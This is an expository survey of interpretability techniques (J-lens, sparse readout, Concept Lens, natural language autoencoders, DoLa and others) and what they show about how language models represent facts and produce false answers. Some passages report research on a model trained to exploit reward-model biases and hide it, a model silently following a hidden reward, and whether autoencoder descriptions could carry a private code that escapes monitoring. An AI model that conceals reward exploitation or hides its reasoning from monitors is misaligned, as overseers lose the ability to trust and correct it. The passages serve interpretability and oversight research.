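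Part of this result follows from the definition of the J-lens, which picks out directions that make the model more likely to say particular words. A test of multi-step reasoning is less circular because the swapped concept is not the word the model says. The test used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the country in a question about its capital. To represent the intermediate concept, the researchers used a probe direction found without the J-lens. The J-space component of that direction held about 10 to 15% of its variance. Swapping this component changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

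The comparison also depends on scale, because the researchers rescaled every swapped vector in the naming experiment to the same size. A component with 6 to 7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, so rescaling makes its effect look larger than it would be at its natural size. Another experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its hidden states, planted one, and asked what it noticed. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

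It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Claude. In the same set of commentaries as Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports only a "weak but positive" effect from the naming experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 texts.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result in an experiment that measured how often a model accepted something after weighing evidence. Swapping the J-space component between two states left acceptance at 45 to 47%, against 47% with no effective change. Swapping the remainder reduced it to zero, whether the J-space component contained 5 token directions or 200. A random change of the same size in the remainder lowered acceptance only to 35%, so general disruption can't explain most of the effect. At the position tested, the J-lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". The part of the state these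 words describe had almost no effect on the verdict, although the words look relevant to it. The paper adds that the result is specific to the J-lens directions, so a split based on other directions might not leave the same information in the remainder.

### What still works without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model uses the J-space for flexible tasks, in which it reports a fact or applies it in a new way, but does not need it for routine processing. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect when one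 sentence of the passage had switched to French. The results were similar across eight passages.

"Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in all of these tasks, so the presence of a token doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line has. On 11 such passages, number tokens were essentially absent from the J-lens readout while the model was continuing the text. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, number tokens appeared, and in one passage the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

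In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a narrower or wider range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was about to output, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. Even with the widest range, performance held up on several of the 14 tasks, including multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding answers in a supplied text. Scores on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on translation, summarisation, analogies and open-ended trivia questions fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

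A task that the model can still do after this removal may still use concepts that tokens could name. The J-lens only approximates the directions that the model uses, and Nanda warns that removing the J-lens directions probably removes only a fraction of a concept. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one item for another in prompts such as "the capital of France is" and checked whether the answer changed to match. At normal strength, this worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens. The results fit both explanations, and both are also possible for the tasks that the model could still do after the removal.

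### Why a small share of variance can matter so much

Variance measures how much a quantity moves the hidden state, which can differ from how much information it carries. Suppose one coordinate is +10 for English text and −10 for French, and another is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, with each value equally common. The variances are 100 and 1, so the second coordinate has about 1% of the total, yet each coordinate carries exactly one bit. Multiplying the second by ten would raise its variance a hundredfold without adding any information. Size matters only relative to noise or rounding, or if the model responds more to larger changes.

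The model can also amplify a small component. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly feed-forward blocks respond to different directions. In the layers with readable output, the response to J-lens directions rose to roughly ten times the response to random ones. The response to the directions in which single neurons write their output showed no such increase. This could plausibly explain the swap results, since a component that is small in the hidden state can have a large effect on later layers.

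Shares of information also don't have to add up to 100%, because the J-space component and the remainder can each hold all of the information about the same concept. The remainder does hold information of its own. The researchers built probes for properties such as the tense of a sentence or the language of a piece of code, and removed each probe's J-space component. Text that had the property still moved these probes by three to six standard deviations. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

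They also showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, but the probe for real Python code barely moved. Someone reading only the tokens could have concluded that the model had mistaken the code for Python.

The small variance share of the J-space is consistent with the Apple result, in which a modest number of token scores revealed nearly everything the hidden state held about colour. The two studies use tokens differently. A J-space component rebuilds the state from a few token directions and leaves out the rest. A token's score compares its direction with the whole state, including that remainder. In the toy model, the truth mark lies almost entirely in the remainder, yet the scores of "Paris", "Rome" and "the" together reveal it exactly. A classifier that receives enough scores at enough precision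 may therefore still recover information that lies outside the J-space.

### Neither study measured truth

Fedzechkina and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers, but their probes predicted properties of the image rather than whether the model had answered correctly. Of these properties, noise was the most closely related to correctness. Heavy noise made the models answer "no" about objects that were there, and a probe using about 70 of Qwen's final logits identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.98. A detector trained on wrong answers in this dataset could therefore do well by recognising noisy images, but it would then miss wrong answers about clear ones.

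Gurnee and colleagues counted a swap as successful if the output followed the new concept, but a concept by itself is neither true nor false. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" involve the same concepts, yet one can be true while the other is false. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records who fills which role. Interventions in the J-space did not change how the models assigned roles, although pushing along the same directions changed what two of the three models output about those roles. If this holds generally, J-space tokens can identify the parts of a claim without showing which claim the model represents.

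The removal experiment gives weak, indirect evidence about factual knowledge. With the ten most active directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 could still choose the right answers to multiple-choice exam questions, but it did much worse on trivia questions where it had to produce the answer itself. At least some of what the model needs to recognise a correct answer therefore seems to lie outside those directions, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

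A later experiment on Minerva-7B, a smaller language model, came closer to testing truth. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a search for prompts where the model held a true answer but gave a false one. The J-lens found 25 such prompts, including all 21 that the plain logit lens found. With only four prompts separating the two, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

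## Meanings that no single token expresses, and readers built to recover them

The logit lens scores single tokens, but many meanings take more than one token to express. The unembedding matrix has a row for "false" but none for "this statement is false", so no score in the readout directly measures whether the model treats a statement as untrue.

### Why tokens and meanings don't match

A token such as "bug" can have several meanings and can share each one with other tokens. A hidden state that represents a software fault may raise the logits of "bug", "defect", "flaw" and their translations together, and none of them has to rank first.

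Names and technical terms often have no token of their own. For instance, "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a document to hijack a model, appears in J-lens readouts as "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the person reading the readout has to recognise that the two belong together. Even some ordinary words, such as "blackmail", take more than one token.

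Propositions are even harder to read from tokens. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related or whether the state represents a claim or a question.

The score of the token "false" is a poor measure of whether a model treats a statement as untrue. It may rise because the model is about to answer a true-or-false question, because the text discusses logic, or because the phrase "false alarm" is coming up. Even when it rises because the model treats a statement as untrue, it doesn't show which statement if the text contains several. A model that rejects a statement may also raise the score of "wrong", "myth", "actually" or the correct answer instead.

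Gurnee and colleagues encountered both problems. When they inserted words that went against a model's preferences into its reply, the J-lens showed "BUT", which suggests an objection without identifying it. They also used "fictional" as a sign that a model had recognised a test, but warn that the word might also rise in a real conversation about fiction.

### Splitting a token's score by meaning

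Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), which He and colleagues used to tell word senses apart, treats the row for "bug" as a mixture of an insect part and a software part. Suppose a state has one coordinate for each part, and the row for "bug" is (1, 1). An insect text gives the state (5, 0) and a software text gives (0, 5). The logit of "bug" is 5 in both cases, but it comes entirely from the insect coordinate in the first and the software coordinate in the second.

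Real rows have no labelled coordinates, so SRP has to learn the parts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each input from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Researchers usually train such networks on hidden states, but He and colleagues trained theirs on the rows of $W_U$. Each row becomes

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are feature directions that all tokens share, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the row for token $v$, and $r_v$ is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. In the main experiments, each row could use at most 256 features. Training also penalised errors in the logit of the model's top token, because equally large errors in two rows can have very different effects on the scores.

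Let $\tilde h$ be a state that a lens has prepared for decoding. The difference between the logits of two tokens, $A$ and $B$, then splits into one contribution per feature and a residual:

$$\tilde h \cdot (w_A - w_B) = \sum_i (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})(\tilde h \cdot d_i) + \tilde h \cdot (r_A - r_B)$$

On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit of "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B was 20.37 higher than that of "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 of this difference and the residual for −0.06. The leading features concerned software faults. One appeared in the rows for "defect", "flaw" and "fault", and another in those for "crash" and "panic". On "The child watched a tiny crawling", the logit of "bug" was 7.7 higher than that of "error", and the features supporting "bug" came from words such as "mosquito" and "insect". The dictionary left nearly a fifth of this second difference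 unexplained.

He and colleagues then tested SRP on 20 ambiguous words in contexts with labelled senses. For each sense, they picked the eight features whose contributions in the training contexts differed most from those for the other senses. They assigned each new context to the sense whose eight features added up to the most. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, in balanced accuracy, which gives each sense equal weight:

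| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 92.3% |
| All of the word's features | 97.0% |
| The full decoded state | 97.1% |
| Eight features per sense, chosen with shuffled labels | 40.7% |

Replacing the state's 4,096 coordinates with the contributions of a word's features, of which there are at most 256, barely reduced performance on this task. The word didn't have to appear near the top of the readout. Its median rank was 10 in Qwen3.5-9B and 174 in Qwen3.5-2B, where a short token list would usually have left it out. But the researchers needed labelled examples to choose the eight features, as they would to train a probe.

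Features can also connect different tokens with related meanings. Where the English and Chinese J-lenses disagreed on the top token, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral-3-8B. Features can separate the concepts behind a single token as well. In Ministral, a group of features for weekday names and another for the number five both contributed to the score of "Friday" after a list of weekdays.

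The dictionary is only approximate. Across six models, it reproduced 72% to 81% of logit differences with the right sign and an error of less than half, compared with 58% to 67% for the best simpler method on each model. For the token pairs closest to a tie, it reproduced 23%. Replacing all of $W_U$ with the rebuilt rows kept the same top token on 90% of states in Qwen3.5-9B but only 33% in Gemma-4-E2B. Training from a different random start divides the tokens among features differently, so a single feature is not a fixed unit of meaning.

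SRP's main limitation for detecting falsehood is that it learns its features from the vocabulary. A feature shared by "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" would combine the synonyms into one number, but that number could still rise on any text about logic.

### Scoring whole phrases

To score "black hole", a lens needs a direction for the whole phrase. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't work, because "hole black" would get the same direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes two extensions of the J-lens by Gurnee and colleagues and compares them with its own method. The Template Lens uses a direction computed in advance for each concept on a fixed list. The Oracle Lens uses additional models trained to generate phrases from a hidden state and to turn phrases back into vectors.

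Gong and colleagues gave the Template Lens a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, which included only 25.7% of the concepts in their test. The Oracle Lens can produce any phrase, but they estimate that preparing it for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

Their own method, Concept Lens, gets its candidates from the model under study. It works as follows:

1. Read the hidden state with a J-lens and take tokens from the ranked list as possible first tokens of a phrase.
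2. Give the model the original prompt and have it complete each of these tokens into a concept.
3. Put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris."
4. Average the hidden states over that neutral sentence, after subtracting their usual values, to get a direction for the candidate.
5. Compare this direction with the original hidden state, using the J-lens to put both in the same coordinates, and rank phrases and single tokens together.

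One prompt asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model presumably has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, and Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

The researchers tested 2,400 prompts of this kind on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a prompt as a success if the unstated concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle range. The average success rate was 21.7% with the Template Lens, 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* says the R-lens estimates the same average Jacobian as the J-lens, but with a modified backward pass. Most failures occurred because the model never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to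 99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens.

The candidates are weak evidence about the hidden state because the model proposes them with access to the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases, so any evidence about the state has to come from the scoring. To test the scoring, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted the hidden state from a paired prompt, which shifted the ranking towards the paired prompt's concept. They also replaced one concept's direction with the other's inside the model. The paired prompt's answer then reached the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

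The success rate depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. With the J-lens, it was 31.5% for Qwen3-14B on the full test, but 0.3% on a subset of prompts that the researchers reworded as questions asking for only the answer. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate on the reworded questions was 56%. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept with this wording. There is no independent record of which concepts a model used, so a missing phrase could mean that the lens failed or that the concept wasn't there.

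One Concept Lens example comes close to a judgement about truth. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. No single token could have expressed the first phrase. But this is one pair of prompts, and the phrase doesn't identify which statements conflict or which of them the model represents as false.

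### Readers that answer in sentences

A sentence can state a whole proposition, and several methods have a language model write a sentence from a hidden state. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts the state into a new prompt that asks the model to describe it. This takes little preparation, but the model may write only what sounds plausible. Gong and colleagues cite later work in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the state. For example, if a text described a blue banana, the model might still write "yellow".

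Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). In one example, a model plays the game Taboo and has to make the user guess "tree" without saying the word. The oracle names the model's goal and the secret word. The training data included conversations with questions and answers, classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicted the text around a hidden state. Adding each type of data improved the results on unfamiliar tasks.

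A researcher could ask an oracle whether the model considers a statement false. But researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know, and nobody has a reliable set of answers about what models believe. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, which probably made both problems worse.

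The same researchers, who work at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to do without questions and labelled answers. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, $V$, receives a hidden state in place of a word's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, $R$, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared error:

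$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

Here $z$ is the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Because a fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a hidden state, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance of the hidden states. Full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

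The two parts could develop a private code, since the objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A description can explain most of the variance without indicating whether a statement is true. In the earlier example, the language of a text accounts for 99% of the variance and the truth of a statement for 1%. A description that left out the truth would lose only that 1%, so training would provide little incentive to include it.

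### Whether the text comes from the hidden state

A reader can produce a correct sentence without finding it in the hidden state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the reader reconstructs the surrounding text from the hidden state and answers from that text alone. Suppose a model has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A reader could reconstruct that sentence and call it false because it learned in its own training that the capital is Canberra. The reader would then be fact-checking the text, which would reveal nothing about what the original model took to be true.

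Many evaluations can't rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full input would probably score highly on all five tests they used to measure how informative NLA descriptions are.

The descriptions also contain errors. On a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often correct if they concerned the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred at neighbouring positions. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. All of these tests concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text, but there is no equivalent check for claims about what the model believes.

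A later experiment tested separately whether an account identifies the right hidden state and whether it describes that state correctly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a surrogate model scored the true account of a hidden state against alternatives in 40 conversations. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other hidden states. Against fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes this to the reconstruction reward, which it says favours whatever distinguishes one hidden state from another rather than the truth of the account.

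The effect of longer training is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more and more unsupported details. Part of the problem is that the reconstructor gives a single best guess, so very different descriptions can receive the same reward. For example, one description might mean that a coordinate is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and another that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer according to the whole range of states that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models,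 it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and detect a silent fabrication. Early training improved performance on every evaluation, but extended training could reduce it on some. Using several layers and positions was one of the changes that helped.

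Other evidence suggests that the hidden state does determine much of the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined hidden states into analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The NLA's descriptions of the results mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. No prompt had produced these combined states, so the NLA couldn't have succeeded just by recovering the words of a prompt.

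Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited NLA descriptions to test whether they capture something the model uses. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at one position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edited text contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the result suggests that the description captured something the model was using. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. A successful edit also supports only the edited claim, not the rest of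 the description.

Results from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a secret aim are harder to interpret. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. NLA descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, though the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. The hidden state may have supplied the full idea, or only a hint that led the verbalizer to produce the rest from its weights. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which would be surprising if the text came from the weights alone.

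### Cost and checkability

The preparation figures below come from different models and graphics processors, so they are only roughly comparable. The NLA figure covers only the reinforcement learning.

| Method | Output | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Token scores | None |
| J-lens | Token scores | About 11 A40-hours per 100 texts (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| SRP | Features behind a token's score | Roughly 6–12 A40-hours |
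| Concept Lens | Ranked phrases | 0.1 A100-hours, given an existing lens (Qwen3.6-27B) |
| Template Lens | Phrases from a fixed list | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 in model fees |
| Oracle Lens | Free phrases | An estimated 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer |
| NLA | A few short paragraphs | About 580 H100-hours for one layer (Gemma-3-27B) |

An NLA also takes much more compute to run than a J-lens. A J-lens needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, so one round of training can serve several versions. The reconstructions became noticeably worse for only the largest of the four models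 they tested.

A lens score is easier to check than a sentence from an NLA. Anyone with the model's weights and the lens matrix can repeat the calculation, and SRP can trace the score to particular directions in the state. An NLA samples its text at random, so a second run on the same state can give different claims, and there is no way to tell which part of the state led to a given claim.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of reader in an automated audit. An agent judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using either J-lens tokens or NLA descriptions. The agent did about equally well with each on four transcripts. On the transcript about rewards for even numbers, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the NLA. The J-lens tokens included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered too weak to establish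 that the model suspected a test. The suspicion was explicit in the NLA descriptions, but the answer key came from the earlier NLA study, so the perfect score doesn't show that the descriptions were right.

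## How false answers look through the lens

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". On a common account of how models recall facts, feed-forward blocks in the lower and middle layers first retrieve facts about the subject at the position of the word "Australia". Attention blocks in higher layers then move the requested fact to the end of the prompt, where the answer's first token becomes the top token in the readout. The model could answer "Sydney" because it didn't retrieve "Canberra", because it retrieved both cities and selected the wrong one, or because "Canberra" was ahead until a later layer moved "Sydney" above it. The earlier readouts should differ between these cases, and two studies from March 2024 looked for such differences.

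### Missing facts and wrong selections

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate retrieval failures from selection failures. They gave tens of thousands of prompts such as "The capital city of France is" to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, three older open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters each.

To check whether a model had retrieved the right answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every feed-forward block at the last token of the subject. They recorded the best rank that the correct answer's token reached in any layer. If the token had reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they counted the fact as retrieved and attributed the error to selection; otherwise, they attributed it to missing knowledge.

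| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors where the answer never reached the top 1% | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors where it did | 78% | 70% | 33% |

When the models answered correctly, the correct token had nearly always reached the top 1% at some layer. But a token can also reach the top 1% by chance. If its rank were random and independent at each of 32 layers, it would do so at least once about 28% of the time. Ranks are correlated across layers, which probably lowers the chance rate, but some of the "selection" errors may still involve facts that the model never retrieved.

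The figure for GPT-J is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J lacks general knowledge, yet it answered slightly more prompts correctly than Pythia did. The lens may instead be less accurate for GPT-J's blocks, since the researchers acknowledge that it only approximates what a block encodes, particularly in early layers.

They also ran a causal test in which they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped the outputs of single blocks between the noisy and original runs. Lower feed-forward blocks at the subject contributed most to the errors they had attributed to missing knowledge, while upper attention blocks just before the answer contributed most to the selection errors. Noise failed to make the model prefer the right answer in 45% of attempts on selection errors,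 compared with 86% when the knowledge seemed to be missing. The division therefore probably reflects a real difference within the models, even if the lens puts some errors in the wrong group.

The model's final uncertainty was nearly the same for the two kinds of error. Average entropy was 4.54 when knowledge seemed to be missing and 4.76 after selection errors. Entropy was slightly lower in the first case, contrary to the paper's statement that missing knowledge makes the model less certain.

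### Errors about facts the model knows

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), Jiang, Qi and colleagues studied only facts that the model could state, to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of its false answers. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat for each fact in several wordings and kept the facts that it got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote "not clear from the provided biographical information".

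They then followed the right answer's first token through the layers at the end of each prompt. At the best layer before the output, the logit lens ranked this token first on 78% of the successful prompts and 31% of the failed ones, and in the top five on 93% and 57%. In most of the failures, then, the fact did not reach the end of the prompt in a form that the lens could read. In nearly a third of them, though, the right answer ranked first at that layer and was overtaken later, which the output alone would not reveal.

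The probability of the token the model produced also changed differently across layers for correct and incorrect answers. When the answer was correct, the probability stayed near zero in the early layers, rose steeply around layer 20 of 32 and stayed high. When the answer was wrong, the token appeared only in the last two layers under the logit lens, but the tuned lens gave it some probability from the first layers on. Jiang and colleagues interpret this early probability as a guess that the model makes before it has finished processing the question.

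Some of the difference between the trajectories may simply be a difference between names and ordinary words, because the tuned lens is biased towards common words in early layers. The wrong answer about Barrow, for example, begins with "not". In a sample of about 200 errors, only about half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were noncommittal or irrelevant, and many of those presumably began with common words too.

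The same worry applies to Jiang and colleagues' detector, a linear classifier that predicts whether an answer is wrong from the output token's probability at every layer. Once trained, it needs no answer key. Using the probabilities from both lenses, it was right 88% of the time on Llama-2-7B-chat and 82% to 88% of the time on three other models. The test examples were a random fifth of the data and had the same relations and wordings as the training examples, so these figures don't show how well the detector would do on a new kind of question.

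The two studies disagree about which blocks are mainly responsible for false answers. Yu and colleagues blame upper attention blocks for selection errors. Jiang and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks near the end of the network pushed the right answer down and the wrong one up. Both could be correct, because an attention block might deliver such a weak signal for the right answer that the last feed-forward blocks can override it.

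### DoLa: favouring what the later layers add

If right answers emerge late, a decoding method could favour tokens that gain probability in the upper layers. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) had already introduced such a method. In its example, the right answer is "Olympia", the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, presumably because it is the right sort of word, while "Olympia" gains probability in the upper layers.

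LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, showed a related pattern. For words such as "was" and "the", the readout barely changed after the middle layers. For names and dates such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", it was still changing in the last few layers.

For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens at a set of earlier layers.
2. Choose the layer $M$ whose readout has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final readout.
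3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token $v$ by how much its log-probability has grown, and apply softmax to the scores:

$$F(v) = \log q_N(v) - \log q_M(v)$$

Here $q_N$ is the final readout and $q_M$ is the readout at layer $M$. Without the third step, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million could score higher than a sensible answer.

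In the toy model from earlier, "Paris" has a probability of 0.19 at the middle layer and 0.67 at the late one. DoLa raises it to 0.79 and lowers "Rome" from 0.09 to 0.04. If we ignore normalisation, the difference between the two sets of logits is the lens reading of what the later layers added, so the middle state drops out of the calculation. That is a problem when the middle layers are already right. Suppose the middle state is (0, 3, 1), which strongly favours "Rome", and the later layers add the same vector as before. The model would give "Rome" a probability of 0.79. DoLa discards "Paris" as implausible, but then gives "the" a probability of 0.82 and "Rome" only 0.18, because the later layers lowered "Rome" relative to "the".

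DoLa's original results were good on some measures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers to choose from, LLaMA-7B scored a true answer highest on 32.2% of questions with DoLa, up from 25.6%. This share changed by about one point or less for the three larger LLaMA models, and fell for one of them. A second measure, which counts all the true and false options, rose by 13 to 23 points in all four models. DoLa evidently moved a lot of probability towards true answers without often changing which answer came first.

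Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa only on the first LLaMA family, and it has had mixed results on others. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer, so contrasting layers does little to separate them. DoLa slightly lowered some scores on Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that no single contrast layer is right for all tokens.

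*PruneCD* (2025) identified a more basic failure in DoLa, whose early readouts were almost perfectly flat on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their average entropy was 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final output and a maximum possible 11.76 for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Subtracting a flat readout takes the same amount from every token, so their order doesn't change.

The method still works on some models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B's score on the stricter TruthfulQA measure rose from 31.5% to 36.8%, but contrastive methods made Gemma-2-2B worse on FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy.

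*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on a harder set of questions, 200 that models got wrong with high confidence and 200 that they got right. It required each version to preserve at least 97% of the right answers. The best version corrected only two to four more answers than it spoiled. Stronger contrast did far more harm, and in one setting on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 1% of the right answers stayed right. The paper attributes these results to middle layers holding no concentrated information about obscure facts, so that subtracting their readouts mostly adds noise.

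Yu and colleagues had found something similar when they used DoLa as a baseline. It corrected Llama-2's answers to 43% of the reworded TruthfulQA questions that the model had got wrong, but to only 27% of such questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attributed this gap to missing knowledge, which reweighting the layers cannot supply. DoLa also turned about 30% of the model's correct answers to search queries into wrong ones.

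### LLM Factoscope: classifying the trajectory

He, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Factoscope*, trained a larger classifier to judge the model's output without changing it. Their detector uses four kinds of input, three of which come from the logit lens: the output token's rank at every layer, the ten most likely tokens at every layer, and the probabilities of those ten. It measures how similar in meaning the top tokens are from one layer to the next, rather than using their identities directly. The fourth input is a map of how strongly the neurons in each layer respond.

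The idea came from examples in GPT-2 XL. Asked who directed *The Shining*, the model produced "Stanley", and that token's rank climbed after layer 22 of 48 to near the top. For a false answer, the answer token's rank was still fluctuating after layer 35, and the top token kept changing in the last few layers.

The detector learns to place true answers close together and far from false ones. It then gives a new answer the label of the nearest example in a small labelled set. On six models, it was right 96% to 98% of the time. When He and colleagues removed one relation, such as books and their authors, from the training data and tested on it, average accuracy dropped to between 67% and 88%, depending on the model. They recommend training on the kind of data the detector will be used on.

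It is unclear how much of this performance comes from the lens. On GPT-2 XL, adding the three lens inputs to the neuron map improved accuracy only slightly on relations seen in training, and more clearly on relations left out of it. This makes sense if neuron responses depend more on subject matter than trajectory shapes do.

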